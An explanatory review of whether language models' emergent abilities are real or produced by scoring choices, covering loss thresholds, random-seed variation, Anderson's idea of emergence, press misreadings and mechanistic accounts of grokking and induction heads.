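The idea that grading could create jumps predates 2023. In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues warned that exact matching on long answers may make a series of small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. Even so, they called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because many classification tasks, in which the model only picks a label, show jumps too. That reason is weaker than it looks, since picking a label is also all-or-nothing. Their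 stronger reason is that strict grading of the final answer to a multi-step problem does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should rise above chance at a particular model size.

Jason Wei, the lead author, replied to the critics in 2023 with *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, published on his website. He accepts that some jumps vanish under another metric but says they can still matter, because exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is useless, and any scheme for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

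Many practical tasks are like this, but with more steps than a sum. The December 2023 Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. In a long chain of reasoning, a single mistake can ruin everything after it. If all 50 steps of a task must succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from about 8% to about 61%. Someone who relies on the finished work has good reason to call that a sudden change in what the system can do, even though no step improved suddenly.

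This makes the word "mirage" misleading for such cases, because the model's success on whole tasks really does jump. The scoring argument refutes only the inference that something in the model must have changed as abruptly as the score.

The jumps also remain at least partly unpredictable. A smooth metric would be very useful if researchers could measure it in small models and extrapolate to predict when exact match would rise sharply, but Jason Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence of anyone doing so. He and his colleagues had the loss curves for their six tasks and still could not predict from small models when the jump would come. Researchers had mostly found the smooth metric only after they knew about the jump. Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it.

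Forecasting has improved since then. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that fine-tunes small models, giving them extra training on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the size of this shift depends on the amount of extra data. By fitting that relationship, researchers can predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. However, developers can forecast overall loss across a much larger gap in compute.

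### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Scoring does not explain every jump, because some remain when the metric is replaced. Jason Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task in which models convert text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on the correct answers still has a large kink, at a point that would have been hard to predict. On some tasks, metrics that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same model size as exact match.

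Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, which measures how poorly, on average, a model predicts its training text. Copies with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

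On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). It is odd that exams and word problems share a threshold, which is part of what makes the result interesting.

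Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold, then began to rise. The Brier score, on which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but this is not clear support for Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither can tell which option is right. The models' scores fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

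The same point applies to the rescored LaMDA tasks. Du and colleagues suspect that those Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, because one of them would otherwise be too low for the smallest model. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing, and the smooth curve was consistent with an ability that appeared late. The continuous metric that Schaeffer and colleagues chose had made the curve smooth partly by giving credit for something other than that ability.

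Du and colleagues propose defining an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With the amount of training data fixed, the scaling law turns a threshold in loss into one in size. If (N₀/N)^α is the part of the loss above the floor L∞, where N₀ is a constant, a model gets below a loss of η only if

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more data, which would explain why abilities first seen in very large models later appeared in smaller ones.

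Their evidence has limits. The main experiments used a single mixture of text and one type of network, and the figure of 2.2 would change if text were split into tokens differently. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which, after a shift in the data, two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. Scores on the four late benchmarks rose gradually once they began to improve. The results are good evidence that someone watching only the early scores would be surprised, but weaker evidence of a sudden jump.

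Other results show sharper changes. Berti and colleagues report an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the facts. A model of a given size learned almost none of the biographies until their share of the text passed a critical level, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and then learned many more. A similar transition appeared as model size increased, and both transitions remained when the researchers measured loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes.

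### The same size, trained many times

Nearly all the curves in this dispute plot one trained model at each size, but training involves chance. A random seed, a number the programmer sets at the start, determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Developers rarely repeat an expensive run with another seed, so each point usually shows only one of the results that training a model of that size could have produced.

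In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within a size. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

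As the networks grew, the share of runs that got above 20% accuracy rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires the third size. A second laboratory with different seeds may place the threshold one size lower. Neither would see that the chance of success had risen with each size. In real experiments with the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds produced a sharp jump across sizes and others a nearly straight line.

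The researchers checked whether strict grading had created the two groups. They replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure that still reflects whether the whole answer is right. The networks still fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not.

A similar split appeared in language models. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, reset part of its final layers to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs had near-zero accuracy, which is below chance because the models weren't producing valid answers. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached an accuracy of 25% or more, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all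 the runs were at or above about that level. A version three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. The loss on MMLU questions also separated into two groups at 10%, while the loss on ordinary training text did not.

The split in this experiment depended mainly on whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. That suggests another reading of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. A model that cannot match the letters A to D to their options will do no better than chance, however much it knows, and its probability for the correct letter will stay near 25%. Part of the late rise on MMLU and C-Eval may therefore reflect learning the format. Learning the format cannot explain the rise on GSM8K, because its word problems have no options.

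Zhao and colleagues disagree with both sides. They hold that the break between success and failure is real and visible in the loss, contrary to the scoring explanation. But they also found that some networks succeeded well below the size at which most did, which contradicts the idea that an ability becomes available at the size where the jump appears. Still, no single-layer network could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared quite suddenly once a network had enough layers.

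How far this applies to large models is uncertain. The addition networks were tiny, and resetting a few layers of a finished model takes less compute than training it from scratch many times but only approximates it. Barez and colleagues cite a study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

### The dispute in 2026

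The scoring explanation still has plenty of support. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that metrics such as accuracy largely drive sharp emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) more cautiously describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Other evidence against sharp jumps does not depend on the choice of metric. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. On all twelve benchmarks, the relationship between size and score was continuous, though often wavy. This is a useful correction to conclusions based on a handful of famous models. But a leaderboard mixes models with different architectures, data and training methods. If each family jumped at a different size, the average across families would look gradual, just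 as it does across random seeds.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. They point to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in networks' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from following a single model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes. A network can learn something abruptly during training even if the chance of learning it rises only gradually with network size.

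The answer depends on the case. Much of GPT-3's jump in addition probably comes from strict grading, although the increase in correct sums still mattered to anyone who needed them. The MMLU threshold is harder to attribute to grading, because the probability of the correct option also stayed flat. For most of the 137 emergent abilities on Jason Wei's list, nobody has published tests that combine continuous scoring, intermediate model sizes and repeated training runs, which would settle the question. Barez and colleagues also consider it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a genuine change in a model's internal mechanisms.

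## How did the two meanings come to be run together?

The dispute over scoring is about curves that compare larger models with smaller ones, but some readers thought its outcome settled whether a network is more than the sum of its parts. This happened partly because machine-learning researchers took their definition of emergence from an essay about physics, and the comparison changed as successive writers restated it.

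### What Anderson argued

In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson, who worked on solids, was answering physicists who thought that only research on the basic laws of nature was fundamental. He fully agreed with them that everything, including the human mind, obeys those laws, a view he called the reductionist hypothesis. But he denied the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who has the laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He thought that chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but that chemists still need laws and concepts of their own, and that finding these takes as much creativity as particle physics does.

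His main example is a series of molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The basic laws apply equally to this pyramid and its mirror image, and in the long run the molecule spends equal time in both forms, because the nitrogen atom passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, invert at a measurable rate. With a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, chemists can ignore this inversion and treat the molecule as permanently left-handed or right-handed. The molecule then lacks the mirror symmetry of the laws that govern it, which physicists call broken symmetry.

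Anderson's series of molecules compares smaller systems with larger ones, as a scaling curve does, which may help explain the later confusion. But he uses it to show how a new kind of description becomes necessary. His argument doesn't require a threshold, and he can make it only because he knows the quantum mechanics that governs every molecule in the series.

Elsewhere in the essay he does write about sudden change. A crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, and the closing lines cite Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Yet he also says that scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, after they had every law they needed. He expected building up from the parts to be "all but impossible",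 but thought that working down from the whole to its parts could be fruitful. The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay.

### From levels of nature to sizes of model

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt was already using the word "emergence" before he connected it with Anderson. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021) was a reply to Bommasani and colleagues, who used the word for behavior that developers induce without constructing it. Steinhardt took emergence to imply that machine-learning systems "can quickly change to look different", so he was using a word that had described how behavior arises to warn about how fast it might change.

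A few months later, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) brought Anderson's essay into the discussion, paraphrasing it as an argument that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively different and unexpected phenomena. This is a fair summary of the essay's last page, but it leaves out the argument about whether anyone could reconstruct a whole from the laws its parts obey. Steinhardt then uses "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from increased scale, and reserves "phase transitions" for the sharp ones.

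His everyday examples include both comparisons. One compares a whole with its parts, since a single water molecule isn't wet and wetness comes from the forces among many of them. Another compares a smaller lump of uranium with a larger one, since a little uranium does nothing special but a large amount packed densely enough produces a nuclear reaction.

The change in the uranium case is sudden, and physicists can explain it entirely from the parts. Each atom that splits causes, on average, k others to split. A larger lump loses a smaller share of the neutrons that carry the reaction from atom to atom, so k rises smoothly with size. If 1,000 atoms split in the first round, about 77 split 50 rounds later when k is 0.95, and about 11,500 when k is 1.05.

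In the examples from machine learning, "scale" can mean how much storage researchers could afford, the size of a network, or the length of its training. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, which helped make it practical to learn translation from millions of sentences. GPT-3's translation score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. In grokking, a network fitted its training problems perfectly after 1,000 steps but began to solve new ones only after about 100,000. The differences among these examples mattered little for Steinhardt's argument that AI systems would keep changing in ways that past trends did not suggest.

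He conceded in an appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, that extrapolating from four examples was "pretty sketchy". To support the forecast, he looked at other sciences and concluded that emergence is so common, especially in biology, that people should expect it in machine learning by default. How well this supports the forecast depends on the kind of emergence. Cells do things that molecules cannot, but that is little evidence of how often a larger network will do something that a smaller one of the same design cannot.

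Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition later in 2022 and described it as rooted in Anderson's essay. In their version, emergence is "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They then narrowed the quantitative changes to training compute and number of parameters, and acknowledged that the word has other reasonable meanings. But they called the qualitative change a phase transition, which removed Steinhardt's distinction between sharp and gradual changes. The phrase "changes in a system" also fits their data poorly, because developers train each model in a family such as GPT-3 separately, rather than adding parameters to a smaller one.

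Schaeffer and colleagues run the two meanings together in their opening paragraph. They first credit Anderson with the view that new properties may appear that nobody can predict "even from a precise quantitative understanding of the system's microscopic details". They then say that this idea recently gained attention in machine learning because of the "emergent abilities" of large language models. But researchers had reported those abilities after looking at the scores of smaller models, not after trying and failing to derive them from a network's weights. The confusion doesn't affect the paper's experiments, because Schaeffer and colleagues later say that they are concerned only with sharp and unpredictable changes with model scale.

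| Work | More of what? | Unpredictable from what? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Atoms in a piece of matter | The basic laws of physics |
| *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* | Storage, compute, data, parameters or training steps | Past trends |
| Wei and colleagues | Training compute and parameters | The scores of smaller models |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, on Anderson | Complexity | A system's microscopic details |
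| Schaeffer and colleagues, on their own subject | Model scale | The scores of smaller models |

### In the press and in Congress

The mix-up had larger consequences once the scoring result reached the public. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), opens with the claim that "large language models are not greater than the sum of their parts." The article also quotes Schaeffer himself as saying that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

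The experiments compared large models with separate, smaller models rather than with their own parts. Even if every scaling curve had been smooth, the largest GPT-3 would still have done sums that none of its individual units could do.

The article also says that nobody needs to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence", and quotes Schaeffer's view that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." These claims treat a reanalysis of old scores as a forecast. Schaeffer's team could grade sums digit by digit, but general intelligence has no agreed test, let alone one that offers partial credit and that small models could take in advance.

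The Science Committee of the US House of Representatives made a different mistake. CSET quotes the committee as writing that the scoring analysis had left an earlier paper "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", and takes that paper to be the one by Wei and colleagues. Whichever paper the committee meant, it confused how abruptly an ability appears with whether larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. CSET draws a comparison with professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at the age of five, even though they improved gradually. Wei and colleagues would not call that emergence, but the players still have the abilities.

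In the best-known example from television, the CBS program *60 Minutes* told viewers in April 2023 that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". It called these skills emergent properties without comparing models of different sizes. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, one Google program "adapted, on its own" to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then said that people in the field call part of the technology a "black box".

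The program was PaLM, a language model, and its training data did include Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which put the share at 0.026%. PaLM was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so that share is roughly 200 million tokens. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete Bengali sentences, but Google had not trained it to translate or to answer questions.

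That is an interesting result about the difference between what a model is trained to do and what it can do afterwards. The broadcast presented it as a claim that the model had learned a language without any data, and the talk of a black box made it sound like a claim about the network's inner workings too. CSET says that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included the idea that language models teach themselves.

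### In recent research

Specialists have made similar substitutions since then, usually in a sentence or two. In their survey, Berti and colleagues quote Anderson's statement that new properties appear "at each level of complexity" and add in a footnote that for language models the levels can be orders of magnitude of parameters and training compute. Anderson's levels were sciences, such as particle physics, chemistry and cell biology. A model doesn't reach a new level in his sense by having ten times as many parameters, just as a crystal doesn't by having ten times as many atoms. Yet Berti and colleagues also correctly note that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence as Anderson understood it.

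In discussing grokking, Havlík moves from suddenness in training to the relation between a network and its neurons. Another team had offered a mechanistic explanation of grokking based on how examples travel through a network. Havlík replies that there is "no satisfactory way", even in principle, to deduce what the network has learned from a description of each neuron's activity, and that "this is precisely an emergence". Whether or not that is true, the suddenness of grokking is not evidence for it, because the same question about neurons would arise if the network had improved gradually.

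Elsewhere in the paper, Havlík makes a good argument against defining emergence by scale. If developers had built only large models, nobody would know that small ones lacked certain abilities, but those abilities would still have causes inside the network.

Another substitution replaces model size with training time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones, then suggests understanding them as phase transitions during training. This has some support, since more parameters and more training both lower the loss, and some abilities seem to depend on the loss. But a jump in ability between finished models of different sizes does not by itself show that a phase transition occurred during training.

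Some writers have kept the meanings apart. The clearest example is the CSET explainer, which was written for policymakers. It begins with the meaning from complex systems and contrasts a car, which engineers design to be understood part by part, with a bureaucracy or a neural network. It then says that people "have begun to use the term 'emergence' differently" for abilities that arise suddenly with scale. A note sets strong emergence aside as irrelevant to deep learning. The explainer concludes that unexpected abilities are "neither magical nor inexplicable".

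The July 2026 version of *Emergence*, by the physicist Ross McKenzie, describes discontinuity and unpredictability as characteristics that people often associate with emergence. It says nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for a whole to have a property that its parts lack.

### Do phase transitions justify the shared word?

There is a serious case for using one word for both ideas, because in many phase transitions a sudden change and a new level of description occur together. When water freezes, its molecules settle into a lattice, and an engineer can then describe the ice by its stiffness, which the liquid lacked, without tracking individual molecules. If something similar happens in neural networks, a jump in a test score may mean that the network has reorganized, and both meanings of emergence would apply to the same event.

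Physicists analyze a phase transition with two quantities, which *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes from a standard textbook. A control parameter, such as temperature, is what the experimenter varies. An order parameter is a large-scale quantity that describes the state of the whole system. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous transition, it grows smoothly from zero. The magnetization m of a piece of iron, for example, is zero above a critical temperature T_c (with no outside magnetic field), and just below it

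m ∝ (T_c − T)^β

where T is the temperature and β is roughly one third. The curve rises very steeply at first, but m never skips a value. Below T_c, this one number summarizes the alignment of an enormous number of atoms, so a new level of description has appeared without a jump. It can even appear without a phase transition. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of fluid dynamics, which replaces the positions and momenta of countless molecules with a few bulk quantities such as pressure, and they stress that "there is no requirement for discontinuity".

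The analogy works best where researchers have looked inside the network. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers, the standard design for language models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The amount by which earlier text reduced the model's prediction error on later text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At the same time, the models formed induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again.

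This is a sudden change, accompanied by a new internal structure. But the gain was about the same in models of different sizes, so a graph of fully trained models by size would have shown no jump except between one layer and two.

Krakauer and colleagues find something similar in work by Guth and Ménard on image-processing networks. In these networks, the test loss rises to a peak and then falls, and at the peak the statistical pattern of the weights changes from one mathematical form to another. They count this as an emergent capability because the change in performance comes with a change in internal organization.

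For most reported jumps in capability, the analogy is much weaker. Havlík points out that phase transitions in physics depend on quantities such as temperature, and that the number of particles plays a different role. A glass of water and a lake both freeze at 0 °C. In Anderson's account, a transition is mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so adding particles sharpens the change but does not trigger it. On a scaling curve, however, size is the quantity that varies. The analogy could still hold, because the amount of uranium does trigger a chain reaction, but freezing water would be the wrong model.

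A physicist can also warm and cool the same piece of iron, while each point on a scaling curve is a different network. Temperature is a single number, but Krakauer and colleagues object that "scale" stands for something far more complicated, which may be a vast body of text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both.

Their most important objection is that a benchmark score is not an order parameter, because it measures answers, which can improve abruptly without any reorganization inside the model. They mention a computer program that works only once it is complete. When the programmer adds the last loop, its performance goes from nothing to full success, though the rest of the program is unchanged.

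Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether a jump in a score resembles freezing or the last loop of a program. Berti and colleagues suggest asking whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behavior, and whether someone can predict the behavior from the circuit's state without knowing the details of the weights. They say researchers have begun to gather such evidence for only a handful of abilities.

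## Can a capability appear suddenly and still be explained by the network's mechanism?

Yes, a capability can appear suddenly and still be explained by the network's mechanism. The jump shows up on a graph that compares several models, or copies of one model saved at different points in training. A mechanistic explanation describes how the components inside a single network produce its output, and researchers test it by intervening on those components. Researchers can therefore plot a jump without looking inside any of the networks, or explain how one network works without knowing how quickly it gained the ability.

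### A case for every combination

If suddenness and explanation are independent, real examples of all four combinations should exist, and they do.

| | Mechanism known, at least in outline | Mechanism unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Modular addition in a small transformer | Converting text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet |
| **Gradual** | Recognizing the identity element in a small algebra model | Predicting the next token of ordinary text in a large language model |

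Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. The mechanism neural networks learn for it is probably the best understood of any they learn. Jason Wei gives the phonetic alphabet task as an example of a jump in performance that still appears when the metric is changed, but apparently nobody has traced what changed inside the models.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) studies a model that learns to complete algebraic facts from other facts in its prompt. The model learned to copy facts from the prompt in a sharp step, but it improved gradually at recognizing the identity element, the symbol that leaves every other symbol unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The paper identifies mechanisms for both skills, so the second is an example of a capability that appears gradually and has been explained. Ordinary next-token prediction also improves gradually,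 and its loss falls so regularly that developers can forecast it, but nobody can fully explain how a large model picks its next word.

### Addition by rotation

Grokking, the late and sudden success on new problems, was a puzzle when researchers first reported it in 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained one instance in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) by reverse-engineering the network. One of those colleagues was Steinhardt, who had brought Anderson's essay into machine learning a year earlier.

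Researchers trained a transformer with a single layer to add modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but nearly every test pair wrong. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its test accuracy rose to almost 100%.

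The network placed the numbers around a circle and added them by rotating. The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where neighboring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. Rotating through both angles gives 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°, the position of 2. This is correct, since 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

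Instead of the angles themselves, the network holds their cosines and sines, the coordinates of points on the circle. It combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 5 and 4 the cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, the coordinates of the number 2. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how closely its position matches that point:

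score(c) = cos(360° · k · (a + b − c) / P)

Here a and b are the two inputs and P is the modulus. The frequency k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With k = 2, each step is twice as long as with k = 1, so the seven numbers go around twice. The scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 are as follows.

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
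| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

At frequency 1, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the best-scoring wrong answers. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because different wrong answers score well at each frequency and only the right answer gets the top score at both. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would hardly work, since the best-scoring wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

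An explanation that fits the network's weights could still be wrong about what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by intervening on the network. When they replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing all the others cut the loss by 70%. When they deleted the part of the neurons' output that carries the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to each of the 113 answers.

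### What changed before the jump

Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could use two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output lacks those frequencies. A network that has memorized its training pairs hardly uses those frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

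| Epochs | Inside the network | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorization) | The key frequencies play no part | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall | Training and test loss both stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Restricted loss keeps falling, the weights shrink sharply | Test loss suddenly drops |

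For 8,000 epochs, the network was building a method for adding, but its test results showed no sign of it. The results jumped when the network lost the memorized answers that had been interfering on new pairs. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily pushes all the weights toward zero, seems to drive both steps, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok this task.

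The paper describes grokking as gradual "rather than being a sudden shift". The circuit did develop gradually, but the test results shifted suddenly. Windows on Theory gives a similar example, in which a network learns to tell whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Its error falls abruptly, although its weights on the relevant bits have been growing all along.

The explanation has also led to predictions. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses the ability after further training on much less data.

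Knowing how a trained network adds does not explain why training produces that method, but later work has filled in much of this gap. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out the gap and tries to derive the network's frequencies from the statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the random starting weights. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights wins. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the noise largely cancels across the group, as in a majority vote.

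In most of their experiments, He and colleagues trained networks on every possible pair. Test accuracy could not jump late in training because no pairs were left unseen. The neurons still settled on single frequencies, so the mechanism does not depend on the jump.

The details vary between networks. Those that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23 used all 11 available frequencies, while the earlier transformer used 5 of 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task. An explanation of how one network adds may therefore not apply to another.

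Networks also grok modular multiplication, and researchers have recently explained how they compute it. Earlier analyses found every frequency present, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the apparent mess came from the method of analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. Test accuracy in these networks still rises just as suddenly, even though the algorithm is now understood.

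### Copying in two steps

Modular addition is a toy problem, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already linked language models' sudden improvement at using earlier text to the formation of induction heads. The paper measured the improvement by loss, so strict grading could not have caused the suddenness.

The mechanism involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. Suppose a text mentions Lake Baikal, moves on to something else, and then reaches the word "Lake" again. If each word is one token, two heads in different layers work together:

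1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The position of "Baikal" now also carries the information that "Lake" came just before it.
2. At the second "Lake", a head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a position that carries this information. It finds "Baikal" and raises the probability that "Baikal" comes next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it is not a stored list of common phrases. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. That would explain why one-layer models never showed the sudden improvement.

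Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the design so that a head could match directly against the token before each position, which made the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the ability to benefit from earlier text.

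The change also brought the kind of mistake that such a mechanism should cause. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing repeated uses of the name "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

The case is weaker for large models, as the paper says. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training and did not run the removal experiments on them, so another mechanism that forms at the same time could account for part of the improvement. The abrupt change also doesn't have to come from an abrupt change in any one head. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads developed this behavior gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

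### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

More recent evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed.

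The tasks were simple and included finishing a string of tokens that had already appeared in full, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people, John and Mary. An ability counted as present once the correct token was the model's top choice. The probability of that token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

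When this happened depended on chance as well as model size. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier in training.

Baherwani and colleagues compared versions of the network saved just before and just after each jump. An attention head's pattern shows how much weight it gives to each earlier token. For one head at a time, they took the pattern from the later version and imposed it on the same head in the earlier version, leaving everything else unchanged. They then transplanted together the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the correct token the most. This closed most of the gap between the two versions, so the earlier one could do the task before it would have learned to on its own. In the copying task, one of these heads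 had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token due to be copied, much like the two steps of an induction circuit.

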